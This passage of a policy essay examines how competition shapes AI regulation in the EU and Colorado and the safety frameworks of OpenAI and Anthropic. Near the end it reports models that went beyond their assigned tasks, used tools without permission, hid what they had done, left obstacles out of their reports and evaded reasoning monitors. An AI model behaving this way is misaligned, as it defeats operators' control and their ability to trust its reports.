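They could avoid that choice by making the rules start only when the standards are ready. But the companies that help write the standards would then have an incentive to work slowly, because each month of delay would postpone their own obligations. A fixed date removes that incentive but risks another last-minute postponement.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks the broader idea that a country should drop safety rules to win the AI race and restore them once it is ahead. Abiri, a law professor, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only under three conditions:

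- **The lead has to last.** Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country would be giving up protection for an advantage that soon disappears.
- **Rules have to slow companies down.** Abiri argues that good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and cites a NIST pilot in which 67% of participants found that a risk management framework streamlined their work.
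- **Speed has to make the country safer.** Abiri expects the reverse, because weaker oversight also makes it easier for others to misuse AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons.

As in the race game, if every government reasons this way, no country gets a lasting lead and everyone has fewer safeguards.

The evidence on the second condition is the weakest. Organisations that join a pilot of a voluntary framework are likely to favour it already, and their experience may not apply to binding law. Abiri also cites strong growth in European AI investment, but investment could have grown despite regulation. The essay is mainly about national security and the rivalry between the United States and China, so it does not show that postponing Europe's rules on credit scoring will hurt anyone.

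Enforcing the AI Act's high-risk rules in August 2026 without standards would have created the kind of uncertainty that Abiri says paralyses companies. Abiri's argument therefore supports finishing the standards more than it supports having kept the original date. In the meantime, people harmed by a high-risk system have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's product liability rules.

### A ban that did not wait for a standard

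The Omnibus also banned AI nudification tools, and the ban took effect within months. Around the end of 2025, the social media platform X made it easy for users to edit photographs with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, and provoked an international outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). In January 2026, X blocked Grok from undressing real people, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X.

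The Commission had proposed the Omnibus before the outcry, and legislators added the ban during the negotiations. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce lifelike nude or sexual pictures, video or sound of a recognisable person who has not explicitly agreed to it. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

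- It intends the system to produce such material.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

A business or professional that uses any AI system for this purpose also breaks the law. The Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal reasons, although other laws, including criminal law, may. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

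An app sold for undressing people in photographs falls into the first category. A regulator can prove the purpose from the maker's advertising and the app's functions without measuring anything.

A general image tool such as Grok falls into the second category, where the law is nearly as vague as it is on accuracy. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the prohibited output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The law does not specify whether three successes in 1,000 attempts to get a prohibited image would be few enough, or how inventive the testers should be. The Commission has drafted guidelines, but its consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

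The ban may be hardest to enforce against small apps, where it is clearest. The Omnibus gives the Commission responsibility for AI built into very large platforms, including X, while national authorities supervise most small apps. In November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

Most of the harm also occurs on small sites, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which showed the politician's biography or portrait next to links to undressing tools. Many of the sites operate from outside the EU,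 where a European fine may be hard to collect. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites too, and want app stores, payment companies and hosts to share responsibility.

### Can a narrow prohibition move faster?

The ban took effect less than a year after the Grok episode, while the Commission waited 41 months for its first AI standard. Eight of the Act's other prohibitions, including bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, also took effect quickly, in February 2025, six months after the Act came into force. They needed guidelines from the Commission but did not have to wait for harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC.

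But the timing of the ban on intimate images was also lucky. Legislators were already working on the Omnibus and had a strong reason to pass it before August. A separate law could have taken much longer, as the AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to publication. The Grok images also caused little political disagreement, whereas companies and consumer groups argue about almost every detail of credit scoring.

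Legislators don't need a technical standard to ban a product if they want no version of it to be lawful. But they do not want to abolish credit scoring or recruitment software, so they need an agreed measure of accuracy to tell good systems from bad ones.

Even so, some of the duties for high-risk systems are as simple as a ban. Employers and banks, for example, will have to tell people when they use such a system to make or help make a decision about them. A bank could do this with one sentence in a letter and would not need a technical standard. The Omnibus nevertheless postponed this duty to December 2027, along with the rules on accuracy and oversight.

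## Colorado's AI law and its changing definitions

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI. Its law covered many of the uses that the EU calls high-risk, including recruitment and lending. Colorado's legislators, like the EU's, postponed the rules shortly before they were due to take effect. But Colorado then replaced the whole law, including the definitions that determined which systems and decisions it covered.

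### Two laws in two years

The first law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required companies to use reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as age, race, sex or disability. The National Law Review reported that Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators later moved the start date to 30 June.

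In April 2026 xAI, the maker of Grok, challenged the law in federal court. On 27 April the court issued a temporary restraining order blocking enforcement during the litigation (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May. Most of it, including the repeal of the 2024 law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the bill left the 2024 law in force for the second half of 2026. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

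The court's order came before the new act and blocked only the old law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's case might also delay the new act, but apparently it has not. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the new act's start date as 1 January.

The new act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by that date. It also lets him clarify how much a system must influence a decision before the law applies. He published a draft on 11 August and promised a revised one by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The revised draft came out on 6 October, and the public hearing followed on 26 October.

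### The old and new definitions

The 2024 law regulated "high-risk artificial intelligence systems". The 2026 law regulates "covered ADMT", short for automated decision-making technology.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered system | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in it | Technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision |
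| Consequential decision | One with a significant effect on whether someone gets a service or opportunity, or on its cost or terms | One about access, eligibility, selection or pay. Prices and terms count only if they are likely to limit access or fundamentally alter it |
| Fields | Education, jobs, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same, without legal services |
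| Required influence | The output assists the decision and *could* change the outcome | The output is more than a minor factor and *affects* the outcome |

The change in the last row matters most. Under the 2024 law, a regulator had to show only that a score could have changed a decision. Now the regulator must show that the score affected the decision, which is harder because nobody can observe what the employee would have done without the score.

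The new law also has more exemptions. It excludes tools that only summarise, translate or draft information for people to review. Most of its duties do not apply to health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

In other respects the new definitions are broader. The 2024 law defined AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A lender that scored applicants by adding up fixed points for income and debt might have argued that its formula inferred nothing. The 2026 law does not require inference. It can also protect people who live outside Colorado but apply for opportunities there, whereas the 2024 law protected only residents.

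A government can also change a term without changing anyone's duties. On 29 September 2026, a White House order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged, as Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026). Colorado changed both the term and the legal test, so some companies lost duties and others may have gained them.

### Which duties changed

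Both laws distinguish between developers, who make a system, and deployers, the businesses that use it to make decisions about people.

| | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; reports of discrimination risks to the attorney general; public statements about their systems | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; a risk management programme; yearly impact assessments; reports of discrimination to the attorney general |
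| Kept, with changes | Information about intended and harmful uses, training data and known limitations | Notice before a decision; an explanation after an unfavourable one; correction of data; human review |
| Added | Notice of significant updates; records of compliance for three years | A 30-day deadline for the explanation; a definition of meaningful human review; broader record-keeping |

The impact assessments would have required lenders to look for discrimination across all their applicants. A rejected applicant sees only her own case, so she cannot tell whether the system treats women or older people worse. The new notices may help her find a mistake in her file, but they are a poor substitute for checking the whole system.

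The 2026 law confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and divides responsibility between them by fault. It also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advised businesses to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately. Colorado therefore now relies more on holding companies liable after harm and less on duties they must meet before a decision.

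The change also removed a legal use for existing standards. Under the 2024 law, a company had a defence if it found a violation through internal review or certain kinds of testing, corrected it, and followed a recognised framework. The examples in the law were NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Both already existed, so unlike the EU, Colorado did not have to wait for a standards body to finish its work.

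The new law drops this defence and the duties it supported. Instead, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated or he thinks it cannot be corrected. This requirement ends in 2030. Neither law lets consumers sue over a violation of the AI law itself.

### A refused loan under three sets of rules

Suppose an online lender uses AI to score loan applicants. An employee makes the final decision but usually follows the score. The lender denies a loan to a woman with a low score.

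California's rules on automated decisions under the state's privacy law also start on 1 January 2027. The table compares them with Colorado's two laws, assuming in each case that she lives in the state whose law applies.

| Question | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 law | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the decision? | Yes, because the score could change the outcome | Probably, because the employee usually follows the score | Only if the employee adds no real review and the privacy law covers the lender and its data |
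| What must she learn beforehand? | That the lender uses AI, why, and what kind of system it is | That the lender uses such technology, and how to find out more | How the system works, which kinds of data affect the result, and her right to opt out |
| What can she learn afterwards? | The main reasons, the AI's contribution, and the type and source of data | The system's role, her rights, and how to request details of the system and data | The result, how the system reached it, and how the lender used it |
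| What can she contest? | Wrong data and the decision, with human review if technically feasible | Wrong data and the decision, with human review as far as commercially reasonable | The use of automation, by opting out, or the decision, by appealing to a person |

The 2024 law might not have applied if the lender were a bank. It treated banks and credit unions as compliant if their regulators examined them under equivalent rules on high-risk AI that also required regular audits for discrimination. The 2026 law has no comparable general exemption for banks, but it lets creditors combine its notice with the one federal credit law requires, as long as the combined notice meets the requirements of both laws.

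Under the 2026 law, the applicant can correct facts about herself but not a score or prediction. If the lender recorded her income as $35,000 instead of $53,000, she can have the figure corrected and ask the lender to reconsider. If the facts are right but the system wrongly predicts that she will not repay, she has to rely on human review. The reviewer must be trained, look at the relevant evidence and have authority to change the decision. The reviewer also must not default to the score, so the employee who usually follows it might not be suitable.

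She would learn more under the draft rules than under the statute alone. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the attorney general released in August, would require the lender to give its main reasons in specific terms. If the score was one of those reasons, the lender would also have to disclose the score and the data behind it. The lender could not just cite its "internal standards or policies", but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. The message in Hand's example of a refused car loan, which mentioned only the customer's "credit profile", would probably not comply.

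California's rules apply when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The rules therefore still apply if an employee only looks at the score and clicks "refuse". If she reads the whole application, her review can take the decision outside the rules even if she agrees with the score every time.

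Many lenders may also fall outside California's rules because of the kind of data they collect. Colorado's act covers data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). The exemption includes personal information governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law that covers much of what lenders collect from applicants. California's rules also exclude many smaller companies, while Colorado's apply to businesses of any size.

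### The dispute over "material influence"

Whether an applicant has any rights under Colorado's new act depends on the meaning of "materially influence". In August the attorney general asked the public to help choose between two tests for material influence. By October he had chosen "Standard 2", which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported. But the Chamber objected to a presumption in the revised draft, as Crenshaw (2026) explained on its behalf in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

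The draft presumes that an output influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. A business can rebut this presumption with evidence from the time of the decision showing, for example, that its employee independently reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw argues that the presumption treats correlation as causation. A trained employee and an accurate tool will often agree, so the presumption penalises accuracy and gives businesses less reason to pay for human review.

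In a hypothetical case, a lender's system recommends refusing 100 loan applicants, and an employee refuses 95 of them. She would have refused 80 of those 95 based on their files alone. The recommendation therefore changed 15 decisions, but the presumption covers all 95, so the lender has to show which refusals the employee reached independently. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to identify the 15 changed decisions from records the lender controls.

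The act's wording also weakens the Chamber's argument. The act lists scoring, ranking and recommending among the ways an output can affect an outcome, so the attorney general could argue that a score can count as affecting the outcome even if the employee would have reached the same result without it.

The Chamber would replace the presumption with a test of the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent examination of the evidence. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, went further and asked the attorney general to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act if a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the tool's output. A lender could then avoid the act by having a chatbot assess applications and an employee give final approval.

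Consumer groups, by contrast, worry that the draft rules are too weak. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, told the October hearing that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. In joint comments, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the rules a positive step but criticised provisions that businesses could use to escape their duties. A test of the reviewer's authority could allow this, since a lender can easily give an employee authority on paper but too little time to use it.

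Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by defining duties by the harm instead of the software's role. A ban on refusing loans because of race, for example, applies whether a person or a program makes the decision, so it needs no definition of AI. The 2024 law partly took this approach. It named algorithmic discrimination as the harm that companies had to prevent, but still used the "substantial factor" test to decide which systems it covered. A law aimed only at discrimination, however, would not help an applicant who is refused a loan because of a wrong income figure. The 2026 law helps her more directly, provided the technology influenced the decision.

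### How much time to prepare?

The Chamber wants the duties in the rules to start no earlier than 12 months after the attorney general publishes the final text. If he publishes it in mid-December 2026, the duties would start in December 2027 at the earliest, about 22 months after the 2024 law's original start date. Technology and banking groups also complained about the timetable at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

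The request is more reasonable for some duties than others. Companies have known since May that they must give notice, correct wrong data and offer human review, and the 2024 law contained similar duties. The October draft adds details that could take months to build into their systems. Deployers would have to name the sources of an applicant's data, including individual data brokers. If they do not hold the data themselves, they would have 15 days to list every third party that does. The Chamber considers this unworkable for a business with many suppliers.

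Weiser's office replied that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind the attorney general later. The 60-day period for corrections gives companies some protection, but they cannot be sure of getting it.

The Chamber also suggested staged dates, which would be a better compromise than postponing everything. Colorado could require the simple notices from January and allow more time for tracing data through suppliers. The Chamber would put human review first, as one of the duties with the greatest effect.

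### Does competition explain the changes?

Colorado's revisions to its AI law narrowed the requirements to fewer systems, delayed the protection by 11 months, and made it harder for companies to know how to comply.

Competition may be the best explanation for the narrower coverage. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry warned that the 2024 law would lead companies to avoid doing business in Colorado. That gave legislators a reason to weaken the law even if they thought its duties were worthwhile. But the warning is about states competing for business, and it may have been a negotiating tactic. The law would have bound rival lenders in Colorado alike, so no lender would have had to be careful while its rivals were not, as happens in the race game. A monopolist would also have lobbied against the cost of yearly impact assessments.

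The new wording also came out of years of negotiation between supporters and opponents of regulation. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) proposed a definition of "covered ADMT", and legislators adopted it almost word for word.

Much of the delay goes back to May 2024, when Polis signed a law that he already wanted legislators to change. They gave themselves 20 months to revise it but did not finish. xAI's lawsuit then blocked enforcement two months before the postponed start date. The lawsuit alone does not show that xAI was trying to keep up with a rival.

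The uncertainty comes mainly from legislatures putting general terms in statutes and leaving the details to later rules. Colorado's legislators allowed less than eight months between the governor's signature and the start date. The attorney general took three of those months to write a first draft, and he had just over nine weeks after the October hearing to finish the rules. Seyfarth warned that the August draft might require considerably more compliance work than the statutes alone suggested. A federal executive order challenging state AI laws has added to the uncertainty.

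Fast-moving technology explains only a small part of the rewriting. Lenders used automated scores long before ChatGPT, and no new product made the 2024 definition obsolete the way ChatGPT disrupted the EU's draft. Newer AI did complicate the rules for developers. The August draft has a separate provision for companies that build a product on another company's language model and sell it to a business that adds its own data. These companies would have to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on, so that the lender using the product can explain its decision.

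## AI companies' safety commitments under competition

Colorado's law deals with decisions about individuals, such as loans. For the most severe dangers of AI, developers mostly decide under their own rules whether a model is ready for release. They set out these rules in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what safeguards they require. Some US states now require large developers to publish one, but the developers still write most of the content and can change it. OpenAI and Anthropic have stated in their frameworks what they will do if a rival is less careful, so their promises can be compared with their conduct.

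### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It rates a model High if the model significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if the model could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

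A short section on "marginal risk" contains an exception. Another company might develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards would then prevent less harm, because people could get dangerous help elsewhere. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability, on three conditions:

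- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions leave a lot to judgement. Suppose 1,000 people ask OpenAI's model for help with a cyberattack, and its safeguards stop 990 of them. All 990 then try a rival's model, which stops only 40%. In total, 604 people get help. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop only 700 people, the total would rise to 720. OpenAI would still be much stricter than its rival, but it would have to decide whether 116 more people getting help was a meaningful increase.

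OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. No outsider has to agree that the rival's safeguards were weak. The advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. A rival's conduct could therefore influence a release without any formal adjustment, and OpenAI would not have to announce it.

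Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a sentence in OpenAI's announcement of the new framework, which said the company "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next sentence of the announcement sets conditions that make this clause narrower than it appears on its own. The clause shows that OpenAI expected its rivals' conduct to affect its own standards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard. The company also cited the growing number of developers with advanced models as a reason for updating the framework.

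Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also tended to respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. OpenAI's clause allows a limited version of this response, since the company may weaken its safeguards when a rival is careless but must keep them stronger than the rival's. However, this minimum falls as the rival's safeguards weaken.

The 2025 framework also dropped persuasion, the category behind GPT-4o's disputed "medium" rating. OpenAI said, without mentioning competitors, that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the risk through other policies. As a result, the framework's strictest release rules do not cover most of the harms in the lawsuits against OpenAI, such as a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions.

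### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

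Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed this unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated the steps it will take by itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

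Anthropic was blunter in its statements to the press. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition was one reason for the rewrite. Anthropic had also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models, and it now prefers to require a convincing argument that a model is safe. It could have made that change and still promised to pause whenever it lacked such an argument.

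Anthropic fears that a careful company would pause while careless ones move ahead. It admits in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it changed its promise because it thought the situation likely. Similarly, in the fear-of-missing-out game, expecting a rival to release is enough to make a firm release too.

The new policy contains three commitments about competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

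| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does so |
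| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. This is the situation Anthropic fears, and these commitments do not require it to delay anything in that case. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly found that a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger.

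The promise to match careful competitors is more useful. With it, Anthropic assures rivals that it will not exploit their caution, and in the fear-of-missing-out game this assurance can lead both firms to wait. But the promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to know whether a commitment applies.

The new policy added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from rivals' models, it has to explain how its safeguards compare with those of its rivals, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report. Anthropic has to publish its reasoning even if its safeguards stay the same, whereas OpenAI's clause requires an announcement when safeguards change.

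### The critics' case

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that safety promises from any AI company are worthless. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO".

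A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive. Rivals, employees and governments may have planned on Anthropic keeping its word under pressure, and they now have less reason to rely on its remaining promises. One of Anthropic's board members defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to change his mind once he heard the Sirens.

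Anthropic can answer that it always described the policy as a living document, and that openly withdrawing a promise is better than keeping it on paper and later breaking it. Its main argument, that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, is plausible. But any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

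This is the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason both in its policy and to the press. The effect on users is less clear, because Anthropic did not name a model that the old policy would have stopped and the new one allowed, and it has continued to restrict its riskiest products, including Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic published three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, so the new commitments may not last long.

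### OpenAI's slowdowns in 2026

OpenAI held back several times in 2026 despite the competition. In June the US government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, although a government-requested delay is weak evidence of what a company would do on its own. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and California later sued OpenAI over its safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber risk.

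The pause covered only parts of the work, and OpenAI released the model 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level and said the company had significantly strengthened its protections. Businesses got access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. While restricting access, OpenAI also used the launch to claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported.

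### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI had planned the launch for October and expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Internal testing found two problems:

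- **Staying within its instructions.** The model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough. It used outside tools and services and went beyond its assigned task without asking permission.
- **Honest reporting.** It showed "higher levels of deception" and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance that skill against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI did not publish the test results with the decision, so outsiders could not check how serious the faults were.

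The academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but didn't want to depend on such choices. Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may leave the fault's cause in place. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

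### How much did waiting cost?

OpenAI's closest competitor was releasing models throughout this period.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 26 October | Outside testers receive GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

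The successor came out 50 days after the announcement. Since OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, its customers got a better flagship model two to seven weeks later than planned. In the meantime, the company could sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It also continued with other models in the 6.1 series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

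The outside testers included SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes 18 days of work, from receiving the model to delivering the final report. An early version of the model, tested with separate screening filters switched off, rarely refused requests on SecureBio's test of evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all safeguards in place had refused them throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if the filters had failed.

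In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI's own preparedness team had about a week to test GPT-4o. Some insiders called the testing rushed, though a team representative called it sufficient. The two periods are not directly comparable because SecureBio tested only biological risks, but its 18 days left time to find a fault, fix it and test again before launch.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that alignment therefore worsened despite the similar scores.

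The faults in reporting resemble one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much more honest than the withheld model. OpenAI could settle this by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's score on the same tests. The score would also show customers and regulators where OpenAI's "bar" is, which they cannot tell from the announcement.

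### Why did OpenAI wait?

OpenAI cited safety when it gave up a planned launch six days after its rival's release, and nothing in the timing contradicts that reason. Competition therefore did not force it to release everything it built. Politics may have affected the date of the announcement, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and OpenAI was under pressure after the July break-in. But a company that only wanted good publicity could have got it without shelving a flagship product.

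The faults were also bad for business, because a company that gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts does not want it to exceed its instructions and hide that it did. Customers who discovered this might have left, and OpenAI could have faced claims for damages. In the terms of Choi and colleagues' model, OpenAI expected to bear much of the cost of an unsafe release, and its tests had already found the problem.

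OpenAI had a different incentive with sycophancy, because the people who tried the flattering GPT-4o update liked it. So the withheld model is good evidence that a company will wait when the fault would hurt its paying customers and it has another product to sell. It is much weaker evidence about faults that users enjoy or that mainly hurt other people. Internal messages comparing what the company expected to lose by delaying with what it expected to lose by releasing would help show how much each consideration mattered.

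### The White House accord

By 2026, leaders of several AI companies were arguing that no company could slow down alone. Semafor reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested as much, at least without help from regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject in a September essay on "pacing the frontier", or managing how quickly the most advanced models improve. His argument fits Anthropic's new policy, which makes the company's strongest promises depend on what its competitors do. The essay shows what Amodei wanted the industry to do, but Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn.

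On 29 September, the day after OpenAI's announcement, companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). In December the White House named six companies that had agreed to its first deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor".

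The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. This may be harmless, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. But until the standards exist, each company and its auditor will have to agree on what to check, and a company could choose an undemanding auditor.

Audits could help OpenAI and Anthropic apply their safety frameworks, because neither company can easily check the other's safeguards. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival lacks safeguards before it may adjust its own, and Anthropic needs strong evidence that its competitors are careful before it promises to match them. Published audit findings could provide that evidence, but rivals would learn nothing from a confidential report to a company's own board. All six companies in the accord are American, so it gives them no assurance about developers in China.

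The accord came too late to have caused OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI may have decided with the meeting in mind. It is too early to tell whether the accord has changed any company's conduct.

### Limiting capability by perplexity

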